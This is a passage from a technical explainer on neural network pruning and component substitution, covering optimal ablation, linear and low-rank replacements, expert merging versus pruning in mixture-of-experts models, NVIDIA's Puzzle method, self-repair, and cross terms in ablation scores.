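$$C(c,s) = L(\text{network with } s \text{ in place of } c) - L(\text{network}).$$

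Deletion is the case in which $s$ always outputs zero.

Deleting a component can raise the loss a lot even when replacing it would raise the loss very little, as with the massive activations. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two components, and the loss is the squared distance from the intact network's output. Component A outputs 10 on every input. Component B outputs 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. Deleting A raises the loss by 100 and deleting B raises it by 1, so B would look like the better one to replace based on deletion scores. But replacing A with a constant 10 doesn't raise the loss at all, while the best constant for B is zero, which raises the loss by 1, the same as deleting it.

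A component with a low deletion score can always be replaced with little loss in performance, as long as zero is one of the allowed substitutes. Some components with high deletion scores can be too, so a search limited to the lowest scores will miss every component like A.

### Constants

The cheapest substitute is a constant, which a network can store and add without computing anything. Li and Janson call their method optimal ablation because it uses the best possible constant. Write $M(x)$ for the intact model's prediction and $M_c(x,a)$ for its prediction when component $c$ always outputs $a$. The optimal constant is

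$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_c(x,a),\,M(x)\big).$$

The loss here compares the altered model's output with the intact model's output rather than with the correct answers, so a constant does not lower the loss by happening to correct a mistake.

No method that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the component is replaced with the constant $a$. Whether a method inserts a fixed value or a randomly drawn one, its expected loss is an average of $g$ over the inserted values, so it cannot be lower than the minimum of $g$, which is $g(a^*)$. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

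Li and Janson checked whether optimal ablation ranks components sensibly by comparing its ranking with that of counterfactual ablation on the task with two names. Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on the same prompt with different names, so that the inserted value conflicts as little as possible with everything else. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. For the median component, the best constant also did slightly less damage than the counterfactual value, although the constant carries no information about the prompt.

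These constants suit one narrow task, in which every prompt follows nearly the same template. A component's output probably varies much more on general text, so a constant would capture less of it. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) tested the MLP in the last of the 32 blocks of Mistral 7B, a language model. Replacing the MLP's output with its average raised perplexity by 4.51, more than the 3.05 from skipping the MLP. An optimal constant could not do worse than skipping it on the data and loss used to fit the constant. But Salfati's explanation is that this MLP matters because of how its output changes from token to token, which suggests that an optimal constant would not help much either.

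### Linear maps

A linear replacement multiplies the component's input by a fixed matrix, so its output changes with the token. Salfati recorded what each block of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B added to the residual stream on 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text, then fitted the matrix that best predicted this addition from the block's input. In GPT-2, $R^2$, the share of the variation that the matrix reproduces, was about 0.95 at every depth. In Mistral, it rose from 0.17 in the first block to 0.58 halfway through the model and 0.93 in the last block.

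Salfati then replaced Mistral's last block with the matrix. To save space, the matrix writes only to the 773 directions that carry 95% of the variation in the block's output, which takes 6.3 million parameters instead of 218 million. Perplexity on held-out text rose by 1.71, less than skipping the block's MLP alone had raised it, even though the matrix also replaced the attention heads. The unmodified model's perplexity was 11.32 in another of Salfati's experiments. If the test text was the same, the replacement made the model 3% smaller but raised its perplexity by about 15%.

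Replacing five blocks in sequence raised perplexity by 151, and the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 along the way. Salfati gives two reasons. If block $n$ computes $f_n$ and its substitute makes an error $\varepsilon_n$, the next block receives

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + f_n(x_n) + \varepsilon_n,$$

so every error stays in the residual stream and the next one joins it. The errors also change the kind of input that later blocks receive, and a block that was nearly linear on its usual inputs may not be nearly linear on these. A cheap single replacement is therefore cheap only while the blocks before it stay as they were.

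Mistral's other blocks are less linear ($R^2$ was 0.64 at block 25), so part of the fall in fit may be unrelated to the earlier replacements. The small calibration set may also have contributed. Mistral's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so 8,192 tokens give only two examples per dimension, and a matrix fitted to more text might work better.

A substitute with a high $R^2$ can still raise the network's loss substantially. In GPT-2, Salfati kept only the 8 directions (out of 768) that carry about 95% of the variation in the residual stream between blocks 3 and 8, and perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. With 256 directions, which carry about 99.9% of the variation, perplexity was still 145. Later blocks evidently depend on small variations that barely affect $R^2$, so a substitute has to be judged by the whole network's loss.

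### Low-rank blocks

One can also shrink the matrices inside a block and keep the nonlinear steps between them, rather than replace the whole block with one matrix. Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) approximates an $n \times m$ matrix $W$ by a product $BA$, where $B$ is $n \times r$, $A$ is $r \times m$, and $r$ is the rank. The product needs $r(n+m)$ parameters instead of $nm$, so a rank of 200 cuts a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix from a million parameters to 400,000.

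Zavadski, Heid and colleagues (2026), in *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers*, compared compressing blocks with deleting them in FLUX.dev, a 12-billion-parameter model that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. They altered one block at a time, either deleting it or cutting its parameters by 60%, and measured how far the resulting set of pictures moved from the original set. Per parameter saved, deletion moved the set by 1.18 on average and compression by 0.23. Both figures varied enormously between blocks, and deleting some early blocks ruined the pictures completely.

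They then compared whole models of equal size, without retraining. The table gives the average quality loss on three benchmarks, as a percentage of the original model's scores.

| Parameters kept | Deleting blocks | Compressing blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 28.3 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 9.9 |

Deletion works better than compression for small cuts. A plausible reason is that FLUX.dev has a few expendable blocks, and deleting them leaves the others unchanged, whereas the compression scheme normally alters 30 blocks. Larger cuts also delete essential blocks, and by 70% the model no longer works.

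Zavadski and colleagues score each block by how much the model is damaged when a compressed version replaces it, then compress the least sensitive blocks most. The ranking mattered only moderately. After retraining, a model with 68% of its parameters lost 0.75% of its quality with this ranking, 1.46% when every block was shrunk equally, and 1.63% with a random ranking. At 49% of parameters, the losses were 4.7%, 6.2% and 9.7%. A ranking mistake does less harm when the badly ranked block is shrunk than when it is removed.

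Language models may not share this tolerance for plain SVD compression. Zavadski and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made them fail catastrophically.

### Merged experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, one expert can replace two. Several methods do this by grouping similar experts and averaging their weights. Lasby and colleagues, who proposed the pruning score REAP, argue that merging introduces an error that no choice of weights can avoid, even though it seems less damaging than discarding half the experts.

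Take two experts with outputs $f_i$ and $f_j$ and gate weights $g_i$ and $g_j$, all of which depend on the token. Their joint contribution is

$$g_i f_i + g_j f_j = (g_i+g_j)\big(r f_i + (1-r) f_j\big), \qquad r = \frac{g_i}{g_i+g_j}.$$

The router thus chooses a new mixture of the two experts for every token, and $r$ describes that mixture. The merging methods in question add the two gate weights together and apply the sum to a single merged expert. If that expert behaves like a fixed mixture $\alpha f_i + (1-\alpha) f_j$, subtracting its contribution from the original leaves an error of $(g_i+g_j)(r-\alpha)(f_i-f_j)$. The best $\alpha$ is the average of $r$, and the mean squared error is then roughly

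$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i+g_j)^2\big]\cdot \mathrm{Var}(r)\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2.$$

It is zero only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or the experts do the same thing.

For example, suppose the first expert always outputs 10 and the second always outputs 0, with gate weights $r$ and $1-r$. If $r$ is 0.9 on half of the tokens and 0.1 on the other half, the original pair outputs 9 on the first half and 1 on the second. The best merged expert outputs 5 on every token, so it is always off by 4 and its mean squared error is 16.

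The derivation assumes that merging averages the experts' outputs. Real methods average their weights, which gives a different result because experts are nonlinear. Splitting the error into three factors also requires that the size of the gates, the mixture and the gap between the experts are only weakly correlated. Finally, the derivation assumes that the merged expert is not retrained.

Even if we grant all of this, the argument shows only that merging introduces error, and pruning does too. In the example, deleting the second expert and giving its gate weight to the first produces 10 on every token, for a mean squared error of 41, which is worse than merging. The case for pruning comes from tokens that use only one of the two experts. Merging changes the output on all of these tokens, while deleting $j$ changes nothing on those that use $i$ alone. Such tokens are common in models with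 many small experts. If the router picks 8 experts out of 128, a token that uses a given expert has on average a 1 in 18 chance of also using any particular other one, though the similar experts that people tend to merge may be used together more often. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither method is better for every distribution of inputs.

In their experiments, pruning scored higher than merging on most tasks that require the model to write. The table gives scores in percent after each method halved the number of experts, using calibration data suited to the task and no retraining. HC-SMoE merges experts with similar average outputs, and M-SMoE merges less-used experts into the most-used ones.

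| Model and method | Coding | Creative writing | Mathematics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, original | 55.8 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| HC-SMoE (merging) | 36.4 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 54.2 |
| M-SMoE (merging) | 39.7 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 45.1 |
| REAP (pruning) | 54.1 | 71.8 | 85.7 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, original | 58.0 | 83.9 | 88.2 | 74.7 |
| HC-SMoE (merging) | 41.9 | 59.3 | 70.0 | 56.4 |
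| M-SMoE (merging) | 28.4 | 39.1 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| REAP (pruning) | 51.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 | 55.4 |

HC-SMoE is ahead on multiple-choice questions in both models. Earlier papers relied on such tests, which explains why they preferred merging. A multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of a few given answers in a single pass. In a long reply, each token depends on the ones before it, and Lasby and colleagues found that the merged models' predictions drifted from the original's faster than the pruned model's as the reply went on. Milder merging did much less harm. With a quarter of Qwen3's experts gone, M-SMoE was within about 1.5 points of REAP on coding, writing and mathematics.

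HC-SMoE also resembles pruning. It leaves many experts untouched and merges the rest into a few groups of several dozen. When Lasby and colleagues limited each group to 32 experts, coding performance got much worse. This is probably because the untouched experts contribute most to the model's performance, and limiting group size forces HC-SMoE to merge more of them.

### Recalibrating the router

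Pruning and merging both change the experts but not the router, which learned to choose among the original experts. Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Is Retraining-Free Enough?*, argue that this mismatch causes much of the remaining damage. Even when all the experts originally chosen for a token remain, changes in earlier layers alter the router's input, so it assigns different gate weights or picks different experts. In a test of compressed versions of Qwen3-30B on 100 questions, the chosen experts matched the original choices less and less in deeper layers.

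The remedy is to retrain only the router. Training runs the compressed model on ordinary web text and adjusts the router to bring the model's next-token probabilities closer to the original model's. The router holds 0.04% of Qwen3's parameters and 0.002% of Mixtral's, and training took about two hours for Qwen3 and about 40 minutes for Mixtral.

Hyeon and Do retrained the router after applying each of six compression methods. Two methods prune experts, two merge them and two shrink them internally, and each kept 62.5% of the experts or their parameters. Retraining improved most benchmarks under all six methods in Qwen3 but made little difference in Mixtral. Mixtral's router selects 2 of 8 experts, which allows 28 combinations, while Qwen3's selects 8 of 128, which allows about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$, so a better router has far more combinations to choose from in Qwen3. Retraining did not restore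 models whose scores had already fallen to near zero.

The gains show that an unchanged router doesn't make full use of the remaining experts. They are weaker evidence that misrouting caused the damage, because the training favors any change that brings the output closer to the original, including changes that work around a missing expert. A new router also doesn't remove the merging error that Lasby and colleagues derived, because it can give the merged expert more or less weight but cannot vary the mixture inside it.

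### Trained modules

The most flexible substitute is a smaller module trained to do the original's job. NVIDIA's Puzzle method prepares several such modules for every layer of a model and then chooses one per layer. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each attention stage had six options: the original, three versions that keep less information about earlier tokens in memory, a linear map, and nothing. Each MLP had nine: the original, six narrower versions, a linear map, and nothing. The 54 combinations per layer give about $10^{138}$ possible models.

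A narrower MLP keeps only some of the original neurons, chosen using a deletion score. If neuron $k$ has activation $X_k$ and adds $X_k W_k$ to the MLP's output, deleting it changes the output by a vector of length $|X_k|\cdot\lVert W_k\rVert_2$. Bercovich and colleagues average this length over a calibration set and drop the neurons with the lowest averages. Deletion scores can thus be used to build a substitute, and replacement scores to choose where to use it.

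Each substitute then learns to imitate the original. It receives the input that the layer has in the intact model, and training minimises

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(o_{\text{original}},\, o_{\text{substitute}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(o_{\text{original}},\, 0)},$$

where $o$ is the output and MSE the mean squared error. A value of 0 means perfect imitation, and a value of 1 means that the substitute does no better than outputting zeros. Because every substitute trains on inputs from the intact model, all of them can train in parallel. This took about a billion tokens.

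Salfati's experiments suggest that a substitute can imitate a component well and still miss what later layers use. Puzzle therefore inserts each substitute on its own into the otherwise original model and measures how much the model's next-token predictions change, usually by the KL divergence. This score is the replacement cost $C(c,s)$ from above, with the divergence as the loss.

The last step is to choose a combination. Let $C_{ij}$ be the cost of option $j$ in layer $i$, and $t_{ij}$ its running time on the chip that will run the model. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the model uses that option and 0 if it doesn't. Puzzle solves

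$$\min \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le T,$$

with similar limits on memory and on the number of tokens per second. This is a mixed-integer program, and standard software finds a good solution within seconds.

The program can find choices that a ranking of layers would miss. Suppose a model has two layers that take 10 milliseconds each. A half-width version of either layer takes 6 milliseconds, and skipping a layer takes none. Halving layer 1 has a penalty of 0.10 and skipping it has a penalty of 0.50. For layer 2, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.90. With a limit of 12 milliseconds, the best choice is to halve both layers, for a total penalty of 0.12. With a limit of 10, two half-width layers are too slow, and the best choice is to skip layer 1 and keep layer 2 at full size, for a total penalty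 of 0.50. Layer 2 is therefore larger under the tighter limit.

Puzzle produced Nemotron-51B from Llama-3.1-70B. The new model handles 2.17 times as many tokens per second and kept 98.4% of the original's average accuracy. On MMLU, the original scored 81.7%, while the assembled model scored 78.4% before joint training and 80.2% after joint training on 45 billion tokens to imitate the original. Many of its layers have a reduced or missing attention stage or MLP, yet it did not collapse as Mistral did with five linear blocks. Two likely reasons are that its substitutes had trained on about 120,000 times as many tokens as Mistral's, and that the program can leave sensitive layers unchanged.

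Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, adapted the method to gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with 128 experts per layer. They ranked the experts in each layer by how much the layer's output changed without each one, then built versions of the layer that keep the top 8, 16, 32, 64, 96 or 128. They scored each version by putting it into the full model and measuring the change in the final vector, which the model converts into logits. The program kept far more experts in the early layers than in the late ones and removed a quarter overall.

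Attention needed a different score because its more efficient substitute lets each token attend to only the last 8,192 tokens instead of the whole text. Most next tokens depend mainly on nearby text, so a score based on next-token predictions can miss the damage this limit causes. Bercovich and colleagues instead measured how well the model answered questions about long documents with each substitute in place, and used the results to replace 8 of the 18 attention stages that attend to the whole text.

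The finished model processes 1.63 times as many tokens per second as the original on long texts and 1.22 times as many on short ones. Its average accuracy was slightly higher than the original's when both models reasoned at length, and 8% higher when they reasoned briefly. The improvement can't be credited to the substitutes, because the new model had also gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and general reasoning. The router and the experts stayed frozen throughout this training, so the other parts of a model can apparently adapt to an old router if trained enough. This qualifies the advice of Hyeon and Do.

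Both versions of Puzzle estimate the damage from a set of substitutions by adding up the damage from each one alone, so a layer gets the same score whatever happens to its neighbours. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (July 2026) replaced Puzzle's single search with three rounds. In each round, they made a moderate cut, briefly trained the smaller model to imitate the original, and recomputed all the scores on the resulting model. The final model has 75.3 billion parameters, down from 120.7 billion, and runs roughly twice as fast, with an average accuracy of 70.7% compared with the original's 71.9%. The cuts were very uneven across layers, which kept between 9% and 62% of the expert parameters that the original used for each token.

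In a direct comparison, the three rounds improved results by an average of 0.57 percentage points across ten benchmarks. The largest gains were 2.2 points on long documents and 1.5 on difficult science questions, while scores on two instruction-following measures fell slightly. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of new scores from that of the extra recovery training between rounds, and it has no error bars. If the gain is real, it is small, so adding up the harm from each individual change seems to have been a tolerable approximation for a cut of this size followed by extensive training.

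### Transcoders

Researchers also build substitutes to make a model easier to understand rather than faster. A transcoder imitates an MLP with a large dictionary of features, few of which are active on any token, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to several later ones. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) pruned a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B to leave fewer features to interpret. On the task with two names, the best 50 feature activations per prompt recovered 30% of the original model's preference for the right name, and the best 200 recovered 43%, so a substitute small enough to read can still reproduce the model's behaviour poorly.

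## Why can components that score low one by one matter together?

Suppose two components carry the same signal and the network needs only one copy of it. Removing either one alone does not change the loss, but removing both raises the loss by 1. Ablating components one at a time therefore gives each a score of 0, and pruning based on these scores would remove both.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives a different answer. Imagine removing all the components one after another and recording how much the loss rises at each step. A component's Shapley value is the rise at its own removal, averaged over all possible orders. Whichever twin goes first costs 0 and the other costs 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. For a set $N$ of $n$ components, with $L(S)$ for the loss when the set $S$ is missing,

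$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[L(S\cup\{i\}) - L(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$. The values always add up to the rise in loss from removing everything, which single ablation scores need not do. But an exact calculation needs the loss for all $2^n$ sets, about $2\times10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, so in practice one has to estimate the values by sampling. COAR, the regression on random ablations, would give each twin a score of only about 0.05 if it removed 5% of the components at a time, because the other twin is missing in only 5% of its runs.

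Shapley values are not a safe guide to deletion either. Suppose there is a third component whose removal always lowers performance by 0.4. Its Shapley value is 0.4, the lowest of the three, so deleting one component by Shapley value lowers performance by 0.4, while deleting a twin would have had no effect. Shapley values do better when two components are deleted, because they remove the third component and one twin, which lowers performance by 0.4, while ablation scores remove both twins, which lowers it by 1. The best order for deleting any number of components is one twin, then the third component, then the other twin. Neither method produces this order, because both give identical components identical scores.

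### Cross terms

The same problem appears in the mathematics of masks. Give each component a mask $m_i$, which is 1 in the intact network and 0 after ablation, and write $d_i = 1 - m_i$. Let $g_i$ be the first derivative of the loss with respect to mask $i$, and $H_{ij}$ the second derivative with respect to masks $i$ and $j$, both taken at the intact network. To second order,

$$L(m) \approx L(\mathbf{1}) - \sum_i g_i d_i + \tfrac12 \sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,d_i d_j .$$

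Removing a set $S$ means setting $d_i = 1$ for every component in it, so the loss rises by

$$\Delta L(S) \approx \sum_{i\in S}\big(-g_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii}\big) + \sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}} H_{ij}.$$

The bracket estimates the effect of ablating component $i$ alone. Adding up single scores keeps these brackets but drops the cross terms $H_{ij}$. For the twins, the loss is $(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$, so both brackets are zero and $H_{12} = 1$. The increase in loss from ablating both twins therefore comes entirely from the cross term.

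Cross terms matter more as more components are deleted, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of deletions. Suppose every component has a single score of 0.001 and every pair has a cross term of 0.0001. Deleting two components raises the loss by 0.0021, close to the 0.002 predicted from the single scores. Deleting 100 components involves 4,950 pairs and raises the loss by 0.595, about six times the predicted 0.1. This is part of the reason the predictions of *Optimal Brain Damage* failed beyond about 800 deletions.

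### Self-repair

In real language models, the compensation is usually partial and comes from later parts of the network. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in the middle of a model on 1,209 factual prompts, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In their examples, only one of the later attention layers responded strongly, and the others hardly changed. This compensation can arise without dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout as the cause, but this model was trained without it.

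Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to a million tokens of ordinary training text. They compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and resample ablation reduces this contribution to about zero. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the expected drop.

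To avoid measuring noise, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens, in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, the repair could be almost zero on one token and larger than the head's whole direct effect on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. An average ablation score can hide both the self-repair and its variation.

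Some of the repair involves no other head or MLP. Before the unembedding, normalisation divides the final vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so ablating the head shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

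$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

With an original logit of 15 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, for a total of $-0.21$. A 2% change in scale is enough to explain the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Another part of self-repair came from a small number of MLP neurons, which differed between prompts. These neurons normally counteract the head's output and do so less when the head is missing. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

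### Spares and counterweights

For pruning, it matters whether the compensating component is a spare, which starts working only after the ablation, or a counterweight, which was already opposing the head before it. For the earlier head with a direct effect of 0.5, a spare adds 0.3 only after the head is removed, whereas a counterweight subtracts 0.3 only while the head is present. The table gives the change in the correct logit.

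| Removed | With a spare | With a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Compensating component only | 0 | +0.3 |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Ablating the head gives the same result whether the other component is a spare or a counterweight, and the cross term is 0.3 in both cases. With a spare, the head's low score is misleading because removing both components worsens the result by 0.5. With a counterweight, the head's true net contribution is 0.2, and the counterweight's score is the misleading one, because removing the counterweight looks like an improvement only while the head stays.

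*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that compensation comes from fixed coefficients already at work before any ablation. The paper tested four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on whether short statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total preference for the right answer.

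Instead of deleting the core, they varied its signal in steps. If $a$ is a core neuron's activation on the prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner. For a neuron with activation 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. Zero ablation then amounts to a dose of −2, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement does. Conventional ablation therefore applies a different, uncontrolled dose on every prompt.

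At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other components contributed to the right answer. These were neurons and similar fixed directions in the weights, chosen because they promote or suppress words to do with truth. The contribution $E_r$ of component $r$ roughly followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ does not depend on the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. Of the 81 components that the core can influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope and acted as counterweights, while 16 had a positive slope and passed the core's signal on. These proportions may not hold for components chosen in another way.

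The best evidence that the components are not spares comes from the intact model, where a spare should contribute nothing. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues identify in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral already opposed the right answer there, by 2.1, 5.7 and 1.5 logits respectively (summed over a true statement and its partner). They supported the right answer only when the core's signal was sufficiently reversed. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the counterweights opposed the right answer by only 0.10 logits.

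The components' contributions changed roughly linearly with the dose. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The contribution of a spare with a threshold would instead stay flat until the core's signal had dropped far enough, then rise. However, each point is an average over hundreds of prompts. If a spare switched on at a different dose on each prompt, the average could also rise smoothly, so the linear fit alone does not rule out spares.

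The weights give a third kind of evidence. A component's $|\gamma_r|$ tended to be larger when the weights it uses to read the residual stream were better aligned with what the core writes there, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 depending on the model. This supports the idea of a standing connection, but the alignment does not predict whether the component opposes or assists the core.

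Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the task with two names, where earlier researchers had described certain heads as backups. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may work differently. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in the four larger models. This need not contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, because replacing a neuron's value with one from a similar prompt may barely shorten the residual stream. For factual verdicts, counterweights now seem the better explanation. But the experiments cover only one kind of question and one answer token, so the irregular repair on ordinary text could still have several causes.

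### Components that need each other

Cross terms can also be negative. Suppose two components are useful only together, so that the loss is $1 - m_1 m_2$. Removing either one or both raises the loss by 1, but the single scores add up to 2, which overstates the damage. One-at-a-time ablation gives both components high scores, whereas adding either one alone to an otherwise empty network would make it look useless.

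Components that matter together can each score low if several of them do the same job or if a first-order estimate misses their effect. For example, the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small steer later heads away from the repeated name in the task with two names. When Gu and colleagues used attribution patching to remove 94% of the model's connections, it discarded some of these heads, while their hybrid of attribution and learned gates kept all four that they looked for.

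The hybrid first prunes lightly, so weakly scored connections remain. The gates then train on all the remaining connections at once, so a connection can be kept for its effect in combination with others. The table compares the hybrid with the two methods it combines. Accuracy measures agreement with a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and the logit difference is how much higher the circuit's logit is for the right name than for the wrong one.

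| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 69.8% | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Learned gates alone | 77.2% | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The improvement over attribution patching comes from the learned gates, which do slightly better without the preliminary cut. The cut nearly halves their running time, but the hybrid still takes about 400 times as long as attribution patching. Gu and colleagues tested only this task on this small model. They also did not measure the exact effect of ablating each S-inhibition head, so the low scores may reflect either small individual effects or errors in the estimates.

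### Scoring whole sets

If single scores miss interactions, one can score a set of components as a whole. Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025), in *ModHiFi*, do this by asking how well a set can reproduce the output of its own layer. Let $Y$ be one channel of that output and $A_i$ the amount that component $i$ adds to it. The subset fidelity of a set $C$ is

$$F(C) = \max_{\delta}\left(1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y - \sum_{i\in C}\delta_i A_i\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y\rVert^2}\right),$$

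where the factors $\delta_i$ rescale the components that stay. A fidelity of 1 means that the set can reproduce the output perfectly.

Suppose a layer adds up three contributions, $x$, $x$ and $0.9z$, where $x$ and $z$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Either copy of $x$ has a fidelity of 0.83 by itself, because doubling it replaces the other copy, and $0.9z$ has a fidelity of 0.17. Selecting the two components with the highest individual fidelity keeps both copies of $x$, and the fidelity stays at 0.83. Keeping one copy of $x$ and $0.9z$ instead gives a fidelity of 1.

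Scoring whole sets of components finds the better pair, but a real layer has too many possible sets to score them all, and finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Kashyap and colleagues therefore rank components by their individual fidelity. They prove that this gives the best set if no two contributions are correlated, but acknowledge that this condition rarely holds exactly, and twins violate it completely. The method accounts for correlations later, when a formula adjusts the weights of the remaining components to make up for the deleted ones.

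Suppose we also assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in a layer can grow only by a limited factor before it reaches the output. Then a small error in the layer can cause only a limited error in the output. Kashyap and colleagues argue that well-trained transformers meet this condition. The reverse doesn't hold, because a large error in a layer may still have no effect on the output.

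The method needs no gradients, labels or loss function, which is useful for published models whose training data are secret. With 10% of Llama-2-7B removed and no retraining, average accuracy on five tasks was 66.0%, compared with 69.0% for the intact model and 60.0% for SliceGPT, an older method that shrinks the model's matrices. With 20% removed, accuracy was 60.6%, slightly ahead of the 60.0% for ShortGPT, which deletes whole layers. With 30% removed, it was 52.4%, behind ShortGPT's 53.3%. These figures come from calibration on synthetic instructions. Calibrating on Wikipedia text lowered the 20% result to 57.2%, a bigger difference than the lead over ShortGPT. The results support combining individual fidelity scores with a good repair step, but the experiments did not test how much a search over whole sets would add.

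### Accounting for correlated units

*Subspace Node Pruning* (Offergeld, Chidiac and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search by changing what each score measures. It orders the units in a layer and scores each unit only on the part of its activity that cannot be predicted from the units before it. This removes the cross terms within the layer, so the scores add up exactly.

Suppose two units have the same activity $x$, with variance 1, and the next layer adds them to get $2x$. If importance is the average squared contribution to that sum, each unit has an importance of 1 by itself, but together they have an importance of 4, because the cross term adds 2. The new scoring gives the first unit 4 and the second 0, because the first unit's activity perfectly predicts the second's. Deleting the second unit then leaves the sum unchanged as long as the next layer doubles the weight it gives to the first,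 and the method calculates this adjustment automatically. Unlike Shapley values, these scores break the tie between identical units and give a usable order of deletion.

The scores depend on the order of the units, and finding the best order is again a combinatorial problem. Offergeld and colleagues use a shortcut, ordering units by the importance each would have if it came last, when only what the other units leave unexplained counts. Duplicate units both end up near the end of the order, but the earlier one keeps their shared importance, so the method does not score both as unimportant.

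Comparing the method with LLM Surgeon, an earlier pruning method, isolates the effect of the cross terms fairly well. Both methods use the same estimate of how sensitive the loss is and adjust the remaining weights in the same way, but LLM Surgeon adds up the estimated loss increases from removing each unit alone. In each round, both methods remove some units and recompute the scores. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text after pruning, without retraining. The intact model's perplexity is 5.12.

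| Rounds | Sparsity | LLM Surgeon | Subspace node pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7,237 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 30% | 4,791 | 19.14 |
| 5 | 10% | 5.27 | 5.49 |
| 5 | 30% | 12.13 | 8.27 |
| 5 | 50% | 7,986 | 19.00 |
| 40 | 50% | 15.67 | 14.88 |

When a method deletes many units in one round, ignoring the correlations between them ruins the model. With 40 rounds, ignoring them makes almost no difference, because each round removes few units and the new scores reflect earlier removals. Accounting for correlations therefore mainly saves computation by reducing the number of rounds needed. Heavy pruning still harms the model, since even the best result at 50% has nearly three times the original perplexity.

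Offergeld and colleagues also compared predicted with actual damage in one block of OPT-125M. In five of the block's six weight matrices, their predictions were more accurate than those of LLM Surgeon, which underestimated the damage at high sparsity, as one would expect if it leaves out positive cross terms.

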